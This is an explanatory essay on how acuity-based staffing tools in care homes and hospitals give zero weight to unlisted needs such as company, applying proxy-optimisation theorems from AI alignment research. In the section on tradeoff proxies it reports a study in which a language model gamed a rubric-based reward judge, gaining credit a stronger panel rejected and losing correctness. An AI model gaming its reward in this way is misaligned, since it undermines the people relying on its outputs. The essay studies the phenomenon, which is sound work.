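# Objectives that give zero weight to needs nobody measured: the case of acuity-based staffing tools

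## What does it mean for an objective to give a need zero weight?

An acuity-based staffing tool is a method, usually a computer program, for working out how many care workers a care home or hospital ward needs. Acuity means how much care a person needs, expressed as a category or as minutes of staff time. A staff member assesses each resident against a list of care elements and enters the minutes each one takes. Most of the elements are activities of daily living, such as washing, dressing, eating, moving and using the toilet, but the list also includes others, such as medication. The program adds up the minutes for all the residents, and a manager divides the total by the working hours in a shift to get the number of staff. A need that isn't on the list adds no minutes, so a manager who staffs to the total gives it zero weight, however much it matters to the resident.

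Suppose a woman of eighty-six lives in an assisted living facility. She needs help in the shower, which takes a care worker 20 minutes. *Acuity-Based Staffing Tool (ABST) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Oregon Department of Human Services, 2022) uses that figure in an example. She also needs company, and does badly on days when nobody sits with her for half an hour. Her facility's staffing tool has a line for bathing but none for company.

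The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Acuity-Based Staffing Tool (ABST) Provider Guide* (2024) gives the example of a day shift with 36.73 hours of assessed care. Each worker supplies 7.5 hours, so the shift needs 4.89 workers, which the facility must round up to five. Suppose the woman lives there and has her shower on that shift. If she could wash alone, the total would drop to 36.40 hours. If three of her neighbours came to need showers like hers, it would rise to 37.73, more than the 37.5 hours five workers supply, and the facility would need a sixth. The total stays at 36.73 hours whether or not somebody sits with her every afternoon, and it would not change if thirty of her neighbours became as lonely as she is.

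She may still get her half-hour of company. Five workers supply 37.5 hours, about 46 minutes more than the assessed care takes. Any company has to come out of this slack, which is also needed for falls, spilled drinks and everything else that nobody timed. How much slack there is depends on judgement. In one version of the example, the Oregon Department of Human Services assigns six workers to the same shift to allow for unscheduled needs, and the slack grows to more than eight hours. The department treats both plans as adequate.

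A floor protects time differently, by setting a minimum that staffing decisions may not go below, whatever the total comes to.

Real lists cover more than the imaginary one. Oregon has required an acuity-based staffing tool in every assisted living and residential care facility since 2022, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Acuity-Based Staffing* page, and the state's 22 care elements include one-to-one leisure activities and "emotional checks". Some of the time staff spend keeping residents company can count under those two elements, but the list has no separate element for it.

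### Where staffing totals matter, and who sets them

In an assisted living facility, residents live in self-contained units and can get help at any hour. The operator decides how many staff to employ, under state rules. In Oregon, Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 443.889* requires the state to check whether a facility consistently staffs to the levels its tool indicates. A nursing home takes people who need both nursing care and help with daily tasks, and its operator sets staffing above a federal floor. That floor is now low. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, repealed a 2024 rule that would have required a registered nurse on site at all hours and a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. The rule had never taken full effect because Congress had already barred its enforcement until 2034, according to PALTmed's *CMS Reverses Long-Term Care Minimum Staffing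 Rule* (2025). Nursing homes must still have a registered nurse on duty for eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing, according to MacEachern's *RIP* (2025). Hospital wards treat patients for short stays. Each Oregon hospital has a nurse staffing committee that develops and approves the staffing plan, and Oregon Administrative Rules' *Nurse Staffing Plan Requirements* require it to measure how often patients arrive, leave and move between units.

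### The true objective and the proxy

The true objective is everything the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Part of the true objective for assisted living is in writing. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Temporary Administrative Order* (2024) defines such a facility as one that serves residents' "activities of daily living, health, and social needs". The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that somebody optimises instead. Here, that means covering the assessed minutes with as few paid hours as possible. An omitted need is one that matters to welfare but does not appear in the proxy.

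The Oregon Department of Human Services describes a staffing tool's total as "one data point" for a facility to weigh when it plans its staffing. The total becomes an objective when a manager with a budget to keep treats meeting it as the only goal. A state inspection that compares the roster with the total probably encourages this.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts the same relation in mathematical form. It describes the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which a person cares about. The person's true utility U rises with each attribute, but the proxy utility Ũ depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The rest are "unmentioned attributes". An attribute k has zero weight if Ũ(s) = Ũ(s′) for any two states s and s′ that differ only in k. For example, two rosters scored by the assessed minutes they cover get the same score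 if the only difference is that somebody sits with the woman under one of them. If company had even a low weight, a large enough loss of it would eventually show in the score, but with zero weight no loss of company changes the score.

An optimiser is a program that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that nobody writing such an objective can list everything that matters, because engineering effort and foresight are limited. Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to count and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. A staffing tool contains the same kind of partial list. A manager who staffs to the tool's total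 can still see a lonely resident in the corridor and override the figure, but an optimiser has only the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their assumptions, if the optimiser settles anywhere, it leaves every unlisted attribute at its lowest possible level. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the model also fits people, for instance anyone who cares about education and works to raise test scores.

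### Three ways to end up with no minutes

Suppose the woman's record shows no minutes for help with eating because a care worker watched her at lunch, saw that she managed alone and entered a zero. Her record also shows no minutes for company, but that is because nobody assessed whether she needs it. Her neighbour needs half an hour's help at every meal but has only five minutes on his record, because somebody assessed his need and allowed too little time for it. An auditor who sees only the facility's total cannot tell these residents apart.

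Even individual records can mislead. The Oregon Department of Human Services explains that staff who use the state's own tool must enter a zero for any element in which a resident needs no help. Some commercial tools instead leave such elements out of the report and keep the finding in the resident's service plan, so a missing element may also mean that the resident needs no help. The last of the 22 elements is a catch-all for additional care, and a facility may omit it if it provides none. A record without it could belong to a resident with no further needs or to one whose further needs nobody asked about.

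Researchers use the Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly (CANE) to distinguish residents who have no need from those whose need is met or unmet. *A cross-sectional study to compare care needs of individuals with and without dementia in residential homes in the Netherlands* describes it as a structured interview on 24 topics, including lack of company. The interviewer first asks whether there is a need, then whether anyone is meeting it. *The unmet needs of older adults living in nursing homes in Mainland China* gives results for about 2,060 residents, with separate counts for no need, met need, unmet need and unclear. Company was an unmet need for 11.9% of them, or roughly 245 people. A staffing tool with no line for company would have shown the same blank for them as for everyone else. Across all topics, 83.2% of answers in the survey were "no need", so anyone who reads a blank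 as "no need" will be right most of the time, which may be why people keep doing it.

A recorded nil can also be wrong. *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia* used caregivers' answers over those of people with dementia where both were available, because people with dementia often report considerably fewer needs than their caregivers do. A mistaken nil is still an error about the size of a need, which a better interview would correct, because the question was on the form and was asked.

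### Why too little time and no line need different remedies

A facility that has allowed too little time for a task can time it again. The Oregon Department of Human Services suggests watching staff do the task, checking call-light data, and asking both the staff and the resident. In its example, a task normally takes five minutes but takes fifteen a couple of times a month, and the facility may enter 7.5. Two long days in thirty give an average of about 5.7, so the department's figure is generous. If the long days become more common, the facility raises the number.

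None of this helps with the need for company, which has no number to raise. Somebody has to notice the need and add a line for it, or the roster has to include time that isn't assigned to any listed task.

The theoretical literature draws the same distinction. Neth calls a measure that leaves features out a "subset proxy" and contrasts it with one that includes every feature but at the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind under the name "tradeoff proxy". The difference is easiest to see when an improvement takes nothing away from other needs. Suppose a volunteer offers to visit the woman every afternoon. Accepting the offer raises the score even if the measure counts company at a tenth of its true worth, but if the measure leaves company out, the score doesn't change and a manager who goes by the score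 has no reason to accept.

Wrong weights can do serious damage even when none of them is zero. Cross and colleagues proved that if people would consider an outcome bad, and no attribute in it can improve without another getting worse, some tradeoff proxy leads to that outcome. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but can still end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, not how often anyone would adopt one.

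There is experimental evidence that scoring listed criteria more accurately does not correct omissions from the list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. A second model judged each answer against a checklist of weighted criteria, and the weighted result was the reward. A weak judge often gave credit wrongly. When the model gained credit for new medical criteria, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of that credit early in training and 65% later on. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so better scoring removed much of that error.

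The checklists still left things out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the checklists, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 in completeness but lost 2.91 in conciseness and 0.85 in factual correctness. Errors and unwanted content received 8.6% of the checklists' weight, so some of what declined was underweighted rather than absent. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the checklists' make-up and the decline as a correlation, and every judge in the comparison was a language model.

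### Neglect by design and neglect by omission

A staffing tool can leave out a need because someone decided that it should not count, which is neglect by design, or because nobody asked about it, which is neglect by omission. The staffing total is the same either way, but only neglect by design involves a decision that people can dispute.

The Oregon Department of Human Services has stated some of its decisions about what a staffing tool should count. It leaves out an activity director's hours because the director's main job is not personal care. When facilities asked about "line of sight" time in memory care, when staff keep a resident in view, the department answered that a tool does not capture it specifically and that a facility should treat the output as a starting point for a rough estimate, though one-to-one oversight for safety must be included. An operator or family who disagrees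 with either decision knows whom to ask and what reason to dispute, but if nobody ever considered a need, there is no recorded reason for leaving it out and nobody to defend the omission.

Many cases fall in between. Neth traces subset proxies to the limits of measurement, since people work with the features they can easily measure. A designer may know that company matters and still leave it out because nobody can say how many minutes of it a person needs. This is a decision about what to measure, but it affects the roster just as if the designer had judged company worthless.

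Company is probably one of these cases, since people who work in care homes already know that residents need it. *Addressing inequity in palliative care provision for older people living with multimorbidity* summarises a Dutch study in which Van den Brink and colleagues used the CANE with 141 nursing-home residents who needed both physical and psychiatric care, and interviewed nursing staff about the residents' needs. Both groups put company among the needs that most often went unmet, although it was one of the topics on which they most often disagreed. In staffing, then, "nobody asked" means only that nobody asked in the assessment that feeds the total, even though carers may have known about the need.

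## How does a staffing tool turn needs into hours, and what does it leave out?

Carers may know that a resident is lonely, but that knowledge changes the roster only if the staffing system allows for it. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, reviewed the research on hospital wards and cite a British government review that had counted over 400 systems by 1982. Griffiths and colleagues sort the systems into a few families, and the effect of an unlisted need on the roster differs between them.

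### The families of tool

The professional judgement method does not require a list of patients' needs. In the version that Telford described in Britain in the 1970s, experienced nurses decide how many staff each shift should have, and a calculation turns that plan into a number of people to employ, with allowances for holidays, study leave and sickness. A nurse can ask for another worker because she thinks her patients are lonely, but the method does not require her to consider loneliness. Griffiths and colleagues also point to ample evidence that people's judgements of how many staff a ward needs follow its past staffing levels.

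A fixed ratio sets the number of patients per nurse for a type of ward, as California's law does. It gives zero weight to every individual need, including showers, because the number of nurses depends only on the number of patients. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Implementation of the Acuity-Based Staffing Tool* (2021) contrasts Oregon's tool with ratios for this reason. California also requires hospitals to use a second system to find patients who need more than the minimum set by the ratio.

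In the Safer Nursing Care Tool (SNCT), which most acute hospitals in England use, a nurse assigns every patient on the ward to one of five levels at least once a day. Level 0 is for stable patients, 1a for the acutely ill and those more likely to get worse, 1b for stable patients who depend more on nurses, 2 for unstable patients who need specialised care, and 3 for those who need support for several organs (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*). Each level has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, including cover for leave and sickness. The number of posts a ward needs is the sum of its patients' multipliers. In the hospital that Meredith and colleagues studied, the average was 1.64 posts per patient, so a ward of 20 patients would need about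 33 posts, or roughly seven hours of care per patient per day.

The multipliers come from observation. According to the Shelford Group (2017), whose chief nurses developed the tool, a researcher recalibrated it against a database of 1,000 wards that had reached a set quality rating. The database recorded about 119,000 nursing interventions. The multipliers average all the care and ancillary work that staff did for patients at each level. If nurses on those wards spent time calming frightened patients, some of that time is in the multipliers, even though no level mentions fear. Fear still has zero weight in the tool, because a ward whose patients are more frightened than average gets no extra staff time for it.

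A timed-task system assigns a number of minutes to each care task and adds them up. In GRASP, a commercial example still in wide use in the United States, staff write each new patient's care plan as a set of specific tasks. Some timed-task systems have more than 200 elements. An unlisted need gets no time of its own, not even an average share, although many systems add a fixed percentage for work away from the bedside. Oregon's tool is also a timed-task system.

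RAFAELA, which Nordic hospitals use, combines two more methods, indicators and regression. Nurses rate each patient's care needs on six dimensions, and the weighted ratings put the patient in one of four classes. Nurses also report how intense their work has been. A regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another, then gives the workload per nurse at which they judge staffing to be "optimal", and this becomes the ward's target. Nurses presumably consider all their work when they report its intensity, including any that the six dimensions don't cover. A ward where patients generally need a lot of reassurance may therefore get a lower target workload per nurse, though one unusually anxious patient would not change it.

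### How Oregon's tool reaches a number

The Oregon Department of Human Services lists 22 care elements in its 2024 guide for operators. Nine concern the body and movement: personal hygiene, grooming, dressing, toileting, bathing, moving between bed and chair, repositioning, walking, and help with eating. Three concern treatment: medication, pain relief without drugs, and treatments such as wound care. The other ten are redirecting residents with dementia, non-drug responses to difficult behaviour, leisure activities, monitoring physical conditions, monitoring behaviour, help with communication, answering call lights, safety checks, housekeeping for a particular resident, and additional services such as walking a resident's dog.

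This covers more of a resident's life than the phrase "activities of daily living" suggests. The department's example of a leisure activity is a resident who enjoys football and needs a care worker to set up the television and snacks three evenings a week. A facility can also count time that staff spend sitting with a resident to distract her from pain, walking with an agitated resident, or answering somebody who calls out repeatedly. Safety checks include "emotional checks". In most of these entries, company is a remedy for something else, such as pain or disruptive behaviour. There is an entry for a lonely resident who calls out all afternoon, but one who sits quietly in her room gets minutes only if somebody has planned an activity or a check for her.

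The list has changed since the state first tested it. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Results of Pilot Facilities Testing Acuity-Based Staffing Tool* (2021), eleven facilities tested a 21-question version in the summer of 2021 and found that it had no line for bathing or leisure activities. The revised list of 23 questions included both, along with call lights, safety checks and help with communication. Before the revision, a facility that staffed strictly to the state's tool would have had no minutes for showers unless somebody entered them under a catch-all question. Staff could spot this gap quickly because they bathe residents every week. Needs that staff don't already meet routinely are probably harder to spot in this kind of trial.

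The revision also cut questions about unplanned care. The original list had six, covering medication after a change in condition, medical emergencies, incidents such as falls, requests such as a snack, occasional help with daily tasks, and anything else unscheduled. The revised list kept one question about unplanned activities, with smoking assistance and pet care as its examples. The facilities had complained that some questions were redundant or vague and that entering times was tedious. The shorter list saves work, but it leaves most unplanned care out of the total, so whoever writes the roster has to judge how much time to allow for it.

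A staff member enters how long each element takes for each resident, how often it happens and on which shift. In 2021 the department referred facilities to average times from a Massachusetts study. The 2024 guide tells them not to apply one average to everybody, so if a resident takes 35 minutes to shower, her record should show 35 minutes. If she needs two workers, the facility must count the time of both. The facility enters this information before a resident moves in, revises it as necessary during the first 30 days, and repeats the process at least every quarter and after any significant change in the resident's condition. A new need that falls short of a significant change can therefore go uncounted for up to three months.

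The department's own program shows a total for each shift of each day and a total for the week. The department advises against staffing from the weekly total, because a weekly average would leave the facility short-staffed on its heavier days.

The last step is to divide the hours of assessed care by the 7.5 hours each worker supplies, which is an eight-hour shift less a 30-minute meal break. In the department's example, 36.73 hours of care works out to 4.89 workers. A facility must always round up, so even a result of 6.2 requires seven workers. The example's 4.89 becomes five workers, who supply 46 minutes more than the assessed care requires. The department also accepts six, who supply 8.27 hours more.

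The total leaves out some work because it belongs to other jobs. The department excludes the hours of cooks, dining-room servers, administrators, and nurses whose main job is residents' health services. Many facilities also employ "universal workers", who cook or clean as well as giving care. Their care time counts, but the facility has to allow separately for their other duties. If it doesn't, a roster of five workers can match the total even though one of them spends part of the morning making lunch.

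### What falls outside the sum

Scheduled needs, such as a shower, are those staff can predict and time in advance. Unscheduled needs, such as help after a fall, arise without warning. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Temporary Administrative Order* defines a staffing tool as one that determines the time necessary for both. In its guide, however, the department describes entering only predictable care as general practice and leaves each facility to write its own policy for the rest.

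Two facility policies that the department gives as examples would each require six workers on its example shift, but the department accepts five. One facility adds ten percent to the tool's final figure, which would raise the shift's total from 36.73 hours to 40.40, or 5.39 workers. Another keeps two hours per shift for unscheduled needs, which would raise the total to 38.73 hours. The department describes its five-worker plan as taking unscheduled needs into account, but the plan leaves only about nine minutes per worker for them, roughly a fifth of what the ten percent rule would set aside.

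Those nine minutes come from rounding. If the assessed care came to 37.4 hours, the facility would still need five workers and would have six minutes to spare across the whole shift. At 37.6 hours, it would need a sixth worker and would have 7.4 hours to spare. If a facility relies on rounding to cover falls, emergencies and conversation, the spare time it gets is unrelated to how often residents fall or want to talk.

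The time that assessed care takes also varies from day to day. For this reason, slides that operators presented to an Oregon Senate committee, *Community-Based Care Acuity-Based Staffing Tools* (2023), describe a tool's output as a range of estimated task times. Griffiths and colleagues cite Belgian observations of nurses settling bedridden patients, in which the middle half of the times ran from 5 minutes to almost 26. Long and short times may cancel out over a shift with dozens of tasks, but Griffiths and colleagues found that nobody knows whether this happens.

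The sum also takes no account of when people need help. Suppose two residents each need 20 minutes of help to get up, and both want to get up at seven. The tool adds 40 minutes, which one worker can provide over the morning, but one resident will have to wait. A similar problem arises when a resident needs two workers at once. The assessed care on a night shift may come to less than eight hours, which looks like work for one person. But if a resident needs two people to lift her out of bed, one worker can't do it, however much time is available. The Oregon Department of Human Services therefore requires facilities always to schedule at least enough staff for such residents and for evacuation in a fire, whatever the total comes to.

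The layout of a building matters because staff have to walk through it and watch the people in it. The department tells facilities to consider long hallways, detached buildings and rooms that are hard to see into. Facilities with separate areas must also plan for each area separately. If the 36.73 hours in the example were split evenly between two cottages, each cottage would need 2.45 workers, rounded up to three, so the facility would need six workers instead of five. The calculation accounts for the separate cottages in this way, but it adds no hours for a long hallway within one building.

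A total in hours also treats one worker's time as equal to another's. The department asks facilities to consider whether new or agency staff need longer to complete tasks. *Professional Judgement Framework* (Saville, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), a guide for English nurses who review the SNCT's results, describes a vicious cycle on hospital wards with many vacancies. In its account, these wards rely on temporary staff, who are less efficient, and so fall further short of what patients need. The guide also cites a study that found a higher risk of death on days with heavy use of temporary staff.

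The Oregon department's list of things to consider also includes charting, meetings, training new workers, residents moving in, outbreaks of illness and broken lifts. The operators' slides contain much the same list. The regulator and the operators therefore agree that the tool's total is only part of the staffing requirement, and the department adds that a resident's acuity "might include more than just the 22 care elements". However, the department does not give a number of minutes for any of these factors. A manager can consider the long corridor and the two new workers, decide that five staff are enough, and have a plan that matches the tool. State inspectors can ask how the facility reached its figure, but they have no second total to compare it with.

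In *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*, Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020) tested the tool on 81 wards in four English hospital trusts over a year. They compared its staffing figures with about 22,000 days of reports from nurses in charge of shifts on whether there had been enough staff to provide quality care. For each hour per patient per day that registered nurse staffing fell below the tool's figure, the odds that nurses reported having enough staff fell by 11%, and the odds that they reported leaving necessary care undone rose by 14%. The tool does measure something that nurses recognise as workload, although the same nurses supplied both the patient ratings and the judgements about staffing.

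The SNCT did not capture all of the nursing workload. When staffing fell equally short of the tool's figure, nurses were less likely to report having enough staff on surgical wards, on wards with more admissions and discharges, and on wards with more single rooms. The result for single rooms is the weakest, and Saville and colleagues describe it as not statistically significant. Admitting and discharging patients is likely to matter more, since the busiest of the 81 wards had 29 times as many admissions and discharges per hour of care as the quietest. The SNCT allows for this work, but an average allowance will be far too small for some wards and too large for others.

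Policy in England and Wales relies on nurses' professional judgement to correct for what the tools omit. Allen, Strange and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems*, studied how this worked in six health service organisations between 2021 and 2023. One nursing director said that three patients might use the same bed in a day, each having an operation, and that the tool's count did not reflect this. When nurses argued for more staff on such grounds, they had to persuade finance and general managers who gave more credence to numbers. A lead nurse described being asked what two extra nurses would do and being unable to quantify the answer. Welsh guidance gives judgement the same weight as the measured data, but Allen and colleagues found that the measurements carried more authority there too. Needs that the tool omits can therefore also be given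 less weight when nurses try to override its total.

### Different tools, different totals

Staffing tools can also assign different hours to the needs they do list. A research review by Griffiths and colleagues describes a study that applied five systems to the same 256 patients. The systems' results correlated highly, so they ranked the patients' needs in largely the same order, but their averages ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of care per patient per day. On a ward of 20 patients, that difference would be about 90 hours a day, or twelve shifts of 7.5 hours.

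Tools that take more into account tend to give higher totals. In one comparison in the review, a system that rated acuity and dependency identified six more hours of care per day than a standard method with fixed hours per patient. In another, a new system with additional categories of care gave a staffing figure twice as high as that of the simpler system the hospital already used. We would expect these results if the simpler systems left out real work. But the new system in the second comparison also had new timings, so the extra categories may account for only part of the increase. A longer list of categories can also count the same work twice.

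A more general weakness is that tools usually staff to average demand, which is a poor guide when demand is skewed. Suppose a ward has 28 patients on eight days out of ten and 18 on the other two. The average is 26, so a ward staffed for the average will be short on those eight days. Griffiths and colleagues cite research that found this kind of skew in ward occupancy. Wards can borrow staff from each other or hire temporary workers, but only up to a point. Saville and colleagues report a computer simulation of four hospital trusts that staffed wards to average demand and could use both of these options. Staffing was still more than 15% below what patients needed on 32% of patient shifts.

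Staffing above the average would help, and it need not cost more. Griffiths and colleagues found two modelling studies in which the best staffing level was higher than the mean. In one of them, the apparent overstaffing saved money, partly because wards with spare staff could lend them to wards that were short. The case for spare staff time is stronger still for needs that no tool lists, because staff can meet those needs only in spare time.

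The review found no evidence that any of these tools gets more out of a given number of staff. Where patients did better after a hospital adopted a tool, the hospital had usually also taken on more staff. For example, three Australian hospitals introduced a method that set minimum nursing hours for each type of ward. Staffing rose and mortality fell, at a cost of about 8,900 Australian dollars per year of life gained, but the extra nurses may account for all of the improvement.

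The tools also don't identify a point beyond which more staff stop helping. In Finland, patients on wards above RAFAELA's "optimal" staffing level did better than those on wards at that level. In an English hospital trust, the risk of death was 9% higher when registered nurse staffing was below the SNCT's planned level, but the risk changed steadily with staffing, with no threshold at that level. A hospital that treats the tool's figure as a target may therefore stop hiring while patients would still benefit from more nurses. Griffiths and colleagues found no trials that compared hospitals using a tool with similar hospitals relying on judgement, so some tools may still help managers put staff where they are most useful.

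An American study in the same review used a commercial patient classification system and found that each shift a patient spent on a ward staffed eight or more hours below the system's target raised the risk of death by 2%. Shifts with unusually many admissions and discharges also raised the risk, whether or not staffing met the target. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this turnover created work that the system did not measure.

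### Do newer tools inherit the same omissions?

Some omissions in the SNCT have since been corrected. Nurses in the study by Allen and colleagues complained that it did not reflect patients who needed a nurse with them at all times. According to Shelford Group's *Improving adult inpatient wards and adult acute assessment units*, the 2023 edition has separate levels for one-to-one and two-to-one care and a separate section for single-room wards. NHS England's *Safer nursing care tool* states that earlier editions for adult wards are no longer valid. A patient who takes up a whole worker for a whole shift is hard to overlook, because the ward has to find and pay that worker. Needs that take ten minutes here and there create no such expense, and it may take much longer for the tool to include them as separate categories.

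Shropshire Community Health NHS Trust received England's national staffing tool for community nursing in January 2023. The national team paused the tool a year later because of problems with its efficacy and has since relaunched it with changes.

Other researchers want to do away with the daily assessment. Meredith and colleagues estimate that scoring every patient on a 30-bed ward three times a day can take a senior nurse up to half an hour. They built a statistical model that predicts a ward's SNCT figure from data the hospital already has. It uses 27 variables, including patients' average age, the proportion of men, diagnoses, how patients reached the ward, and an early-warning score that nurses record on admission. They trained the model on three quarters of the ward assessments from one hospital trust and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.078 posts per patient, or 4.9%.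 On a ward of 20 patients, that is about one and a half posts out of 33, and the error would be within about four posts in 95% of cases.

The researchers trained the model on the SNCT figure and tested it against the same figure. A model with no error would reproduce the SNCT exactly, including whatever it leaves out. The model can therefore miss a need even when it appears in the hospital's data. The proportion of patients diagnosed with anxiety or depression is one of the 27 variables, but the model can give it weight only to the extent that such patients tend to receive higher SNCT levels. If nurses spend an hour a day reassuring anxious patients and the levels don't reflect it, the model can't learn to include that hour.

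The model also has gaps that the SNCT does not. It included each patient's early-warning score on admission but no later scores, so its estimates could not reflect a patient getting worse. It also had no information about operations. It tended to underestimate high workloads, especially on the surgical high-care and renal transplant wards. Meredith and colleagues had removed two wards with especially poor predictions before building the final version, so the overall accuracy figure excludes them.

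Automation would also remove some of the nurses' discretion. Nurses placed 59% of patients on general and high-care wards in level 1b, and Meredith and colleagues suspect that some inflated their ratings in the hope of getting more staff. A prediction from hospital records would prevent this, but it would leave out the judgment of a nurse who rates a patient a level higher because she knows that he needs a great deal of time for reasons that no level describes.

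A Swedish team instead included more of the needs that are hard to measure. In *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe NAM-S, a tool with 67 items, among them anxiety, a high need for social interaction, and relatives who need support from staff. They argue that such factors are difficult or impossible to quantify in an electronic record. If so, a model that uses only records will miss them, and someone who knows the patient has to report them. The researchers included the item about relatives because nursing staff raised it in discussions.

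However, a listed need does not always affect a patient's score. Nurses using NAM-S score each patient from 1 to 3 for basic care and again for advanced care. The criteria for a 3 come first on the form, and once a patient meets one of them, the nurses can ignore the rest. The need for company is listed, but it has zero weight for a patient whose physical needs already give her a 3 for basic care, even if she is desperate for company. Three registered nurses and three assistant nurses agreed on the ratings, and nobody timed the tasks. The tool also leaves out work that does not belong to a particular patient, such as preparing equipment and meals.

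Dellesjö and colleagues tested NAM-S in ways that can miss a need the tool leaves out. Ten nurses and assistants who had used the tool rated how relevant each item was, and every item passed. They could add comments, but the relevance score covers only items already on the list, so a list with an important gap can score as well as a complete one. Agreement between raters has the same limitation, because even perfect agreement would show only that they read the list in the same way. When the ten rated 25 written cases, the reliability of their average rating was 0.955 for basic care and 0.905 for advanced care, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the standard conversion, this is about 0.68 and 0.49 for one person rating alone, although on the wards nurses are supposed to rate patients together.

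A stronger test is to check a tool against patient outcomes. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) compared the nursing hours required by a patient classification system with the hours available, and linked this coverage to deaths in hospital, readmissions, infections and avoidable critical complications. A tool that helps predict them is useful, but it could pass this test while allotting no time to company or reassurance, as long as these outcomes were no more common among lonely patients.

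Asking nurses about the workload as a whole avoids relying on the list. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* measures staffing by how far bedside nurses agree that their assigned number of patients is safe, on the grounds that hours per patient can miss changes in acuity and in the resources available on a ward. A nurse can take anything she has noticed into account when she answers, but her answer does not record what she considered. Because the question is about safety, she may well call a workload safe even if it leaves her no time to sit with any of her patients.

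## Why does optimising a partial measure drain what it omits?

A staffing tool that omits the need for company may do no harm while a manager is willing to override its total. The loss begins when someone pushes a score up, or a cost down, and only the listed needs count, because every minute spent on an unlisted need could then go to something that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two theorems about this. Most of the argument about staffing follows from the first, which takes only a few lines to prove.

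### The exchange argument

In their model, a person cares about attributes s₁ to s_L. The proxy utility Ũ depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attribute levels is possible. A function C, which rises with every attribute, represents the resources a state of the world requires, and a state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, bᵢ. The optimiser moves through feasible states, increasing Ũ towards its highest feasible value.

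By Theorem 1, if the optimiser settles on a state s∗, every omitted attribute k is at its lowest possible level there: sₖ∗ = bₖ.

To prove it, suppose the optimiser has settled on a state s∗ in which some omitted attribute k is still above its lowest level. It can lower k by a small amount ε. Because C rises with every attribute, this frees resources to raise a listed attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state is s′ = s∗ − εeₖ + δeⱼ, where eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of each attribute. This state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, since Ũ rises with j and does not depend on k, so the optimiser would not have settled on s∗.

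The proof does not depend on how much the person values k. A resident could care about company a thousand times more than about bathing, and the optimiser would still remove the last minute of it. The proof assumes that lowering k frees something useful, that more of j always raises the score, and that nothing stops the optimiser along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the end state may not be a poor one, since people who care very little about k might choose its lowest level themselves.

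### How far welfare can fall

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the end state is certain to be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if driving the proxy to its limit must bring true utility down to u or lower. The theorem is an equivalence between two statements. The first is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The second is that, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ is below B.

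Compactness here means, roughly, that a change pushed far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that diminishing returns can ensure this. They define the "sensitivity" of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resource. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms and that every unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the resource. Further gains in the listed attributes are then worth less and less, while the omitted one keeps falling.

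The condition on bₖ matters more for a care home. It requires an omitted attribute to have enough room to fall. If the attribute can fall without limit, so can the person's utility, and this is the case behind the warning that optimisation can leave people "arbitrarily worse off". Company can't fall below zero minutes. The theorem establishes only that a threshold B exists for each level of welfare, and for very low levels B may be below zero minutes, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that welfare will fall that far. The worst that a tool can do by omitting company is to leave a resident clean, fed and alone all day, but if it omitted time for drinks, zero minutes could kill her.

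### A hundred minutes

Suppose a care worker has 100 minutes a day for the woman from the first section and splits them into x minutes of personal care and y minutes of company. Let the woman's welfare be 2√x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra minute is worth less than the one before, and the 2 gives personal care more weight than company. The facility measures only x.

| Personal care, the measured score | Company | Welfare |
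|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 22.1 |
| 98 | 2 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 |

At the even split, moving a minute from company to care helps her, because the extra care adds about 0.14 to her welfare and the lost company subtracts about 0.07. At 80 minutes of care and 20 of company, the gain and the loss are both about 0.11, and her welfare is at its highest. Each further minute moved to care lowers it. At 98 and 2, her welfare is back to its level at the even split, although her score has almost doubled. Moving the last two minutes of company to care then lowers her welfare slightly more than moving the previous eighteen did.

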